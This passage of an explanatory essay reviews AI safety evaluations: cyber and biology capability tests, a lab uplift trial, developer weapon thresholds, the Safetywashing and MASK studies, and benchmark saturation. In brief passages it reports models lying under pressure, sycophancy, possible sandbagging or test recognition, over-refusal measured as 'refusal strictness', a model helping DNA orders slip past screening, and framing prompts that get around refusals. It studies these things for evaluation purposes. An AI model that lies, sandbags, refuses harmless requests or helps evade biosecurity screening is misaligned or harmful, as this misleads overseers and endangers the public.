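For the last three tests, the reference figure is higher than the experts' typical score, according to SecureBio. On the pathogen test, even the weakest of the thirteen models scored 48.3%. Anyone can download these models, so expert-level answers to such questions no longer come only from a few companies' servers.

### Tests in which the model has to do something

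An exam cannot show whether a model can carry out a long task, but in computer security this can be tested directly fairly easily. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 exercises from four professional hacking competitions. In each, the model must run commands on a computer to find a weakness and use it to obtain a secret piece of text. To grade the attempt, a program only has to check whether the model submitted that text. In one exercise, a login page gives away the username and password, and a programming mistake lets an attacker skip the one-time code.

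Cybench measures the difficulty of each exercise by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Of the eight models tested in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving seven of the 40 exercises (17.5%). GPT-4o solved five. Without hints, no model solved an exercise that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

Developers have since moved on to tests that are closer to real attacks. Anthropic's tests for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, include ExploitBench, ExploitGym and tests based on the Firefox browser and on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches open-source software for bugs. Anthropic described the overall cyber capabilities of Mythos 5.1 and its sister model, Fable 5.1, as the strongest of any models it had released. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that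 it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel ways of attacking, but temporarily gave it a wider margin of protection against jailbreaks, which causes more false alarms.

Biologists have also built tasks of this kind, in a set called ABC-Bench. In one task, the model must divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier could make and a laboratory could rejoin. This is ordinary work in biology, but it could also help someone prepare a pathogen's genes. Three of the thirteen open models passed every attempt that counted, and Beam passed 23 of 28. A second task tests whether a model can get a dangerous sequence past the software that screens DNA orders. The best model averaged 46.2%, while Beam averaged 27.9% and never refused. Reflection AI cautions that success on the computer may not carry over to a real supplier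 or laboratory, because each task uses only ten sequences and no one ordered any DNA.

### Ruling a danger out

A low score on these tests is more informative than a high one. If a model clearly lacks a skill that an attack requires, it cannot supply that part of the attack. A model that has the skill may still be useless to an attacker for many other reasons.

Suppose that 20 of 100 models could help a novice cause serious harm, and that 19 of those 20 score high on a test, as do 48 of the other 80. Only one of the 33 models with low scores is dangerous, so a low score reduces the chance of danger from 20% to 3%. Of the 67 with high scores, 19 are dangerous, so a high score raises the chance only from 20% to 28%.

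This works only if the tester has tried hard to bring out what the model can do. If careless testing let six of the 20 dangerous models score low, six of the 38 low-scoring models (16%) would be dangerous, which is hardly better than not testing at all.

Evaluators can easily test carelessly without noticing. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o three attempts at each Cybench exercise and changed only the software through which it issued commands. It scored 17.5% with one version and 10% with another that should have given it more freedom, though the difference is only three exercises and some of it may be luck. On the DNA-screening task, Beam's score rose from 27.9% to 51.6% when the evaluators counted only its best of three attempts for each sequence. An attacker could also try three times, but would have to recognise which attempt was best.

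Refusals can also make a model's score understate its knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had to tell models they were cybersecurity experts taking part in a challenge, because some refused otherwise. On the virology test, Reflection AI counts any refusal as a wrong answer and does not report refusals separately. Somebody who trained an open model not to refuse might get a higher score than the published one. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or do worse than they could.

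The larger difficulty is that models now do well on most of the tests that are easy to run, and a test can rule out a danger only while models fail it. By May 2025, Anthropic had reached this point with one of its thresholds. According to a summary of its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with weapons, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. Once the tests can no longer rule out a danger, a developer has to either assume the model is dangerous or find out what people can actually do with it.

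### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

The direct way to measure how much a model helps people is to give it to some, give others only the internet, and compare how well they do. Researchers call the difference uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly chose who could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The rest could search the web and watch videos.

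Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless one that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

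Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. AI may have helped with growing cells, which 68.8% of people with AI completed, compared with 55.3% of those without it. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with AI also got further through the individual steps at 21 of the 22 points that the researchers tracked.

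So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of those with it to complete the core tasks. With the numbers they got, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose afterwards. It estimates that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold effect from mid-2025 models, but compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

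The same models were already beating experts on written biology tests when the trial began. The transcripts suggest some reasons why the models did not help participants more. When participants had to choose DNA fragments and design sequences, the models often gave wrong answers, and novices could not tell that they were wrong. Forty per cent of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

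Novices did benefit greatly from AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with and without AI on written and programming tests, including the virology test and the DNA-fragment task. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The average score on the DNA-fragment task rose from 0.167 to 0.778. One long written virology test showed no clear difference between the groups. Together, the two studies suggest that novices can get good answers from a model and still fail in the laboratory.

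It is unclear whether that is still true in late 2026. Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out, and Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. One obstacle they found may have shrunk, since several open models now design DNA fragments almost without error. People are also getting more used to working with AI. Poor manual technique and contaminated cells are harder for a chatbot to fix, and the trial left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. A new trial with current models could settle much of this, but it would need many more participants or easier tasks to avoid recording only nine successes again.

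### How developers use the scores

Several developers have written safety frameworks that name dangerous levels of ability in advance and require stronger protection once a model reaches them. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making novel ones. Anthropic uses the Virology Capabilities Test as one of its CB-1 evaluations, according to the changelog of its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

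Treating a model as past CB-1 inconveniences ordinary users. When the safeguards flag a biology question put to Fable 5, the system switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these switches by about 85%. Many of the switches had affected people with everyday questions about their health or studies. A threshold based on what a model might do therefore restricts a lot of harmless use, which gives a developer a reason not to set it too low.

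Reflection AI, by contrast, rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", although the model beat the expert reference on all four knowledge tests. The company gave the same rating for chemical weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Its report stresses that the tests do not measure whether a model improves anyone's laboratory work. That is a fair reading of a high score, and Hong and colleagues' trial gives it some support. But a high score gives no reassurance either, and once a company releases a model's files, it cannot switch suspicious users to a weaker model.

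For CB-2, Anthropic relies less on written tests and more on what experts achieve with a model. In September 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. These weaknesses limited how well the model could replace scarce human expertise.

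Anthropic made the same decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes some of the evidence. Teams of experts used the model to work on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have done the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

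Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the CB-2 threshold, but he complains that outsiders cannot tell what result would have triggered it because Anthropic has not made this clear. The estimate of working days rose by nearly 80% in two months, and the decision stayed the same. That decision may be right, given the poor feasibility scores, but a reader cannot tell whether an estimate of 30 days would have changed it. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also revised how it defines its threshold for novel weapons in August, which makes earlier and later decisions harder to compare.

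The shortage of automatic tests adds to the problem. The *Review of the CB risk determination* for Mythos 5.1, an outside assessment, criticises Anthropic's dependence on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automatic test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Expert teams can notice bad judgement that a multiple-choice exam would miss, but they are slow and expensive, and 16 people are too few to measure a small change.

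Developers partly make up for this by comparing each model with the last. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic concluded in July that Opus 5 had not passed the higher thresholds because it seemed about as capable as Mythos 5, which had not passed them. He found this reasonable, but relying on such comparisons repeatedly is less reassuring, because many modest improvements can add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming.

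Mowshowitz worries more about a sudden jump. The case for keeping Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 depends on particular failings of the model, such as its poor sense of which technical details matter. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around them, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". A user could find a better way of working with a model that has already passed its tests, and the developer would have no new release to prompt more testing.

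## The 2024 challenge: do safety scores measure safety or general ability?

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika advised researchers to report a measure of general ability beside every safety score. Two years later, Hendrycks and others from the Center for AI Safety and several universities checked how well existing safety benchmarks distinguish safety from general ability. Their paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), found that about half of the benchmarks they examined ranked language models in much the same order as ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. A developer could raise its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model, then announce the result as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

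### One number for general ability

The method starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each test of ability. The main analysis used 26 open chat models and 12 tests, including MMLU, school mathematics problems and questions about everyday physical situations. Ren and colleagues rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

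They then reduced each row to one number by principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise a table with many columns. It finds the weights w₁ to w₁₂, with squares that add up to 1, for which the total

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

varies as much as possible from model to model. Here z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores. These weights make up the first principal component.

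This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, because models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between two tests was 0.675. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or about 70%, of the variation, and all the weights would be equal. The capability score is therefore close to a plain average. Mixtral 8x22B came first with 4.85, or about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on a typical test. Qwen 1.5 0.5B came last with −7.56.

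The last step compares the order of the models by capability score with their order on a safety benchmark, where a higher score always means safer. If no models tie, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models keep the same order except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Identical orders give 100% and reversed orders give −100%. The paper calls this figure the capabilities correlation and treats anything below 40% as low. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

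### Similar names, opposite results

The table shows some of the results. For the last two rows, the team used image classifiers and measured ability by ImageNet accuracy.

| Benchmark | What raises the score | Capabilities correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Rejecting common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7 |
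| BBQ, clear passages | Answering correctly when the passage settles the question | 76.8 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safety training | −31.4 |
| BBQ, ambiguous passages | Not falling back on stereotypes | −37.3 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Doing less harm in text adventure games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |
| WMDP biology | Failing questions on hazardous biology | −87.5 |
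| ImageNet-A | Recognising photographs that fooled an earlier classifier | 97.9 |
| Gradient attacks on ImageNet | Resisting small changes computed to mislead the classifier | −41.8 |

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but a model can do well on ETHICS by knowing what people consider wrong, whereas MACHIAVELLI measures how the model behaves in a game. ImageNet-A and gradient attacks both count as tests of adversarial robustness, but ImageNet-A is a fixed set of natural photographs, and better classifiers simply recognise more of them. A gradient attack searches for weaknesses in the particular network being tested.

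Attacks prepared in advance may add very little to what a test already measures. AdvGLUE takes questions from a language test and adds typos and misleading word changes designed to fool older models. Its capabilities correlation was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the same parts of the original test.

BBQ shows how a safety test can contribute to safetywashing against its builders' wishes. The builders included clear passages as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, since a model needs only ordinary reading comprehension to answer questions about the clear ones. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on the clear passages as a safety metric. Desai and colleagues found in 2026 that BBQ accuracy ranks models much as a reasoning test does, which suggests that the problem has persisted.

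### How the Brier score lets accuracy in

How closely a safety score tracks general ability sometimes depends more on the metric than on the questions. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated weather model gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on 70% of them. Ren and colleagues scored calibration on MMLU in two common ways and compared each with accuracy on the same questions. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score but only 20.1% for root mean squared calibration error. For image classifiers on ImageNet, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%.

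The difference follows from the formula. Consider only the answer a model chooses. Let c be its confidence and a the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For answers given with confidence c, the average is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

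The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. The second, called the refinement term, shrinks as *a* approaches 1, so an accurate model gets a good Brier score even if its confidence is somewhat off.

Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model B is right 90% of the time but always reports 99%. Its score is 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Lower is better, so model B gets the better score despite being overconfident.

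Ren and colleagues therefore recommend calibration error. They accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model, because accuracy then changes little. But the refinement term also rewards a model for giving different confidence to answers that are more and less likely to be right, which is useful. Suppose model C is right 60% of the time, like A, but is 90% confident on half the questions and 30% confident on the rest, and is right exactly that often in each half. Its Brier score is 0.15, much better than A's 0.24. Users can tell from C's confidence which answers to check, which they can't do with A. Calibration error doesn't measure this advantage, because it is 0 for both models.

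The contrast between the metrics is also less stable than the MMLU figures suggest. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, calibration error had a 47.9% correlation with accuracy among chat models, above the paper's 40% threshold.

### Does a high correlation discredit a benchmark?

All these correlations compare finished models, so they do not show whether a particular method makes a given model safer. If a new training technique added ten points to every model's TruthfulQA score, that would be a large improvement, but the models would stay in the same order and the correlation would still be 81.2%. Some evidence suggests that targeted work can achieve more than scale. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on AI agents, reports that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than growth in general capability would predict.

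Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping the model fixed and changing only the method. Ren and colleagues reply that norms of this kind rarely last. Early work on corrupted images included measures that controlled for general ability, such as relative mCE, but later papers went back to measures more closely tied to accuracy. They note, however, that anomaly detection researchers still commonly compare detectors on the same model. Their complaint therefore applies much more strongly to a company that releases a larger model and presents its TruthfulQA score as progress on safety than to a paper that compares two methods on one model.

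A high correlation can also be good news. If larger models really do repeat fewer misconceptions, ordinary development is solving a real problem. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online post about the study, accepts this and argues that safety researchers should leave such problems to the rest of the field and work on those that persist as models grow. It also favors looking for training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to general capability. If researchers found such methods, the benchmarks for those properties would start to correlate highly with capability. Readers therefore cannot tell from a high correlation alone whether a benchmark measures safety badly or measures a problem that people have learned to solve.

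The advice also assumes that today's trends will continue. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they had picked up more popular misconceptions, but the trend later reversed. Someone who had calculated the correlation early would have concluded that scale made the problem worse. The team thinks a similar reversal is likely for sycophancy.

One reader of the post pointed out that newer models tend to be both more capable and more carefully trained for safety, so a correlation may reflect the history of AI development more than anything about the benchmark. Someone could also lower the correlation by adding models with a lot of safety training. A co-author agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models are included, and suggested calculating them within a single family or type of model. The co-author still defended them as a practical starting point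 for guessing which problems will persist.

Another reader asked about the size of the differences, which a rank correlation ignores. A benchmark can have a correlation of 90% even if the best model beats the worst by only two points, which is too small a gap to advertise as a breakthrough. The co-author agreed that the paper would have made this clearer by reporting the spread of scores.

### A capability test with its sign reversed

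The WMDP result is the clearest case in which a negative correlation does not indicate a separate safety property. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, and Ren and colleagues counted wrong answers as safe. Models that know more science in general also know more about dangerous viruses, so they score as less safe. If Ren and colleagues had counted right answers instead, the same data would have given a correlation of +87.5% for biology, higher than for TruthfulQA.

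Ren and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are not prone to safetywashing, which is correct in that a developer cannot improve the score by making a model more capable. But these benchmarks still largely measure general ability. It therefore makes sense to ignore the sign of the correlation when asking what a benchmark measures, as Desai and colleagues do when they test whether a benchmark belongs with others that share its label.

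Because lower accuracy on WMDP counts as safer, a very small model that guesses every answer gets close to the best possible result. Its developer could also mislead people by presenting this weakness as safety. Unlearning research guards against this by testing general ability too.

### How stable are the figures?

With only 26 models, the correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% range around a measured correlation of 40% runs from about 0% to 70%, so the paper's threshold cannot reliably separate high correlations from low ones. The range around TruthfulQA's 81% is about 60% to 92%. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent, but eight of them belong to the Qwen 1.5 family. The difference between TruthfulQA and sycophancy is far too large to be due to chance, but many smaller differences in the study could be.

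The results also depend on the kind of model. The main figures are for chat models, but the team also tested 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. For ambiguous BBQ passages, it was 30.8% among base models and −37.3% among chat models.

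TruthfulQA's correlation also depends on the scoring rule. When chat models wrote their own answers and a judge marked only whether they were true, the correlation was 32.8%. A model can do well under that rule by declining to comment. When the score also reflected whether the answers were informative, the correlation was 72.9%.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found the same sensitivity in safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of these benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can read records of what an agent did and decide whether each is unsafe. Among the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of 85% with its MMLU score. With 20 models, the correlation fell to 16%. The R-Judge score also appeared to trade off against avoiding harmful tasks on AgentHarm, another benchmark, with a correlation of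 −64% among seven models, but the correlation was 2% among 18. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

R-Judge's official metric, called F1, had a much higher correlation with MMLU, at 76%. F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right, and gives no direct credit for clearing harmless records. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

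2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

which beats five of the 21 real models. As with the Brier score, a benchmark can look more or less like a capability test depending on how its builder counts the same answers.

The capability score itself is also open to doubt. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main component extracted from a table of benchmark results is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns's statistical model, which separates size from ability, predicts results on unfamiliar tests more accurately than the existing method based on principal components. The original study is consistent with this argument, since its capability score had a 96.5% correlation with training compute among base models. Using a proxy for size does little harm if the aim is to find out which problems larger models will solve, but it matters more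 if someone takes a safety test's high correlation with the score as evidence that the test measures reasoning in particular.

### Scores that are independent of ability but still misleading

Ren and colleagues warn that a low capabilities correlation does not make a benchmark good, because its scores can follow some other trait that has little to do with safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for such traits in the answers that up to 192 models gave on eight safety benchmarks. They used a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the level of each test-taker together. One underlying trait explained only 47% of the variance between models, while three explained 77%.

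They call the first trait refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, ranked models very similarly. Both had strong negative correlations, between −67% and −77%, with a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A developer could therefore raise the refusal scores by making a model refuse more of everything, without making it more capable. Truthfulness, the second trait, was almost unrelated to strictness. Neither an average of all eight benchmarks nor a check for capabilities correlation alone would reveal these differences.

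Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks identifies a more basic problem, which is that scores measure actual harm only indirectly. A benchmark builder turns a broad worry, such as toxicity, into a set of prompts and then turns the model's replies into a number. Each step may lose part of the original worry. If a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, for example, users do not necessarily suffer half as much harm.

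The review found that 81% of the benchmarks cover only risks that their builders defined in advance, and that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Such a rate can give an insult the same weight as usable instructions for a weapon. Of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish levels of severity, only 14 give a principled reason for the levels. Most of the benchmarks (68%) test isolated exchanges, although people often use chatbots in long conversations. Nearly all (94%) acknowledge some uncertainty, but usually only in a disclaimer.

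Even a careful benchmark can have some of these faults. Yu and colleagues examined AIR 2024, which takes its list of risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies and gives half credit for ambiguous replies. They praise its coverage, but it reports refusal rates without a margin of error, and most of its prompts come from a language model rather than real users.

Language model benchmarks in general have similar weaknesses. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same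 paper agreed only moderately.

One of their recommendations is directly relevant to safetywashing. If a test requires factual knowledge it is not meant to measure, they advise builders to test that knowledge separately and adjust the score so that a model does not lose points for lacking it.

### MASK and the advice to report correlations

The honesty benchmark MASK had already applied this idea. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes, made to get someone else to accept it.

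MASK has 1,500 examples, 500 of which the builders keep private to detect overfitting. One example concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The model first gets a prompt with a reason to lie about the fact, such as a role in which the truth would be inconvenient. It then gets three neutral questions about the fact, and a consistent answer counts as its belief. For yes-or-no facts, it also gets two indirect questions. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief.

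MASK counts a model as honest but inaccurate if it believes the rate was 15% and gives that figure even under pressure. A model that gives 11.4% when asked neutrally and 4% under pressure is accurate but has lied.

The paper lists lying rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. This shows that benchmark builders can measure accuracy and honesty separately, whereas TruthfulQA mixes them together.

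However, the negative figure may exaggerate how much less honest larger models are. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of all examples on which a model lies, and a model cannot lie on an example where it has no consistent belief. If a small model has a belief on 50% of the examples and a large one on 90%, and each lies in 40% of those cases, the small model lies on 20% of all examples and the large one on 36%. The small model then looks more honest, although both lie equally often when they have a belief. Ren and colleagues did find that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often. In one of their other analyses, they left out the examples on which a model had no belief, and doing the same here would give a fairer comparison.

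Researchers have also used MASK to develop ways to make models more honest. Its builders raised the honesty of two small Llama 2 models by adding an instruction to be truthful and, separately, by adjusting the models' internal activity, though neither method eliminated lying. Later the same year, *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) used the benchmark to develop another method that adjusts internal activity.

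MASK is weaker evidence that the field took up the advice to report capabilities correlations. It reports correlations with training compute rather than with a capability score built from many tests, and several of its builders had also worked on *Safetywashing*. Others have cited *Safetywashing* mainly as a warning. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites its correlations as a reason to question what safety benchmarks measure. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) includes the problem in a catalogue of risks for people writing technical standards under the EU's AI Act.

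Many benchmark builders still do not measure ability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 24 of 40 agent benchmarks as measuring only safety, so their results cannot show whether a safe agent is also useful. Outside groups have later measured ability for some benchmarks, as Wang and colleagues did for R-Judge. Builders should now find this easier to do themselves, because Desai and colleagues have published the answers and scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Anyone who runs a new safety test on the same models can compare the rankings without rerunning the capability tests.

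## How benchmarks saturate and are gamed, and which remedies work

A benchmark that measures the right property can still stop being useful, either because models become so good at it that their scores bunch together or because developers find ways to raise the score without improving anything else. Most of the remedies researchers have proposed help with only one of these problems.

### From 8% to 74% in 22 months

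By late 2024, leading language models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, an exam that many studies use to measure general ability. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, responded with a much harder test of 2,500 questions, including one about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that nearly 1,000 experts contributed, attracted partly by $500,000 in prizes.

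The table shows how quickly scores rose. The figures after the first come from *Watson & Holmes* (2026), hugobowne's summary page *Humanity's Last Exam*, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| When | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0 |
| February 2026 | Top of the public leaderboard | about 38 |
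| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8, or 64.7 with tools |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53.3 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2 with tools |

Phan and colleagues thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025, which seems to have been a few months too early. Comparing the first and last rows somewhat exaggerates the gain, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and o1 could not. Tools such as web search added about eight points to Mythos Preview's score.

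The low initial scores were also partly deliberate. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models, and human reviewers considered it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, from which the reviewers chose the final set. Some of the failures were due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into small differences between scores near zero.

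Scores on other hard tests have also risen quickly. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems in four tiers. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, and Fable 5 scored 88% a few months later.

### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index that compares a benchmark's top score, s₁, with its fifth-best, s₅:

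R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m)

S = exp(−R²)

The denominator is the standard error of the gap, roughly the difference that chance alone would typically produce between two equally good models. R is the actual gap measured in standard errors. If the scores are equal, R is 0 and the index S is 1. Akhtar and colleagues call S high if it is at least 0.7, very high if it is at least 0.9, and very low if it is below 0.01.

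In ordinary statistics, m would be n, the number of test items. They use √n instead because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to dominate the results. This choice matters a great deal. Suppose the top model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88% on a test of 2,500 items.

| Effective sample size m | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Category |
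|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (the default, √2,500) | 6.3 points | 0.32 | 0.90 | very high |
| 2,500 (every item) | 0.88 points | 2.26 | 0.006 | very low |

The same two scores can count as different or tied, depending on the rule used. With every item counted, the gap exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, so the test can still distinguish the models. But they would be tied under the leaderboard rule described in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, which ranks one model above another only if their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Here the intervals overlap, running from 88.8% to 91.2% and from 86.7% to 89.3%.

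The index also rises when the top scores cluster at any level. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model always counts as being at the ceiling. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best of the original models that could read images scored 8.0% and the fifth-best scored 3.0%. The default formula already gave the new exam an index of 0.30, on the border between low and moderate saturation. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this issue. They call clustering well below the ceiling "stagnation" and note that a new kind of model can make such a test informative again.

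### What 60 benchmarks showed

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 with very high saturation.

Using the full number of items instead of its square root barely changed the order of the benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But only 11 of the 60 stayed in the same category, and most moved to a neighbouring one. A larger m can only lower the index, so the count of 29 would be the same or smaller under the ordinary formula. The study is therefore better evidence of how saturated benchmarks are relative to each other than of how many are saturated.

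The most consistent predictors of saturation were age and a small test set. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age stood out in a model that combined all the factors. Citation counts and appearances in company reports added little predictive value beyond age.

The effect of test size is partly built into the formula. With scores of 90% and 88%, the default index is 0.98 for a test of 100 items and 0.36 for one of 250,000. Test size and the index would therefore be correlated even if models improved equally fast on small and large tests. The advice to build larger tests is still sound, because they are better at separating similar models.

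Keeping the test set private did not clearly reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four had been saturated, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could have been anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Secrecy stops developers from training on the questions, but models that really do become better at mathematics will still approach the maximum score on a secret mathematics test.

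Multiple-choice and open-ended tests showed no clear difference in saturation, and writing questions from templates made no clear difference either. Tests built by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. English-only tests looked more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also about 16 months older on average.

### Should a test stay the same?

Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing tests regularly, because a fixed test gets easier to optimise for. The Center for AI Safety's guide to benchmark design recommends nearly the opposite, because scores from different years are comparable only if the test has not changed.

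Examination boards face the same conflict and handle it by repeating some old questions in each new paper. Benchmark builders could do this too. If last year's model scores 60% on the repeated questions and 50% on the new ones, the new ones are apparently about ten points harder, and the builder can adjust for that. But the model may also have done better on the old questions because they were in its training data. To tell which explanation is right, the builder would need several models, preferably including some that finished training before the old questions came out.

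The choice also depends on how the builder uses the test. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works can run the old and new methods on the same version, so updating the test between projects does little harm. A regulator who wants to know whether models have become more dangerous since last year needs a constant test, or at least a reliable way to link one version to the next. Humanity's Last Exam has both a fixed public set and a rolling version that can take new questions.

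### Contamination

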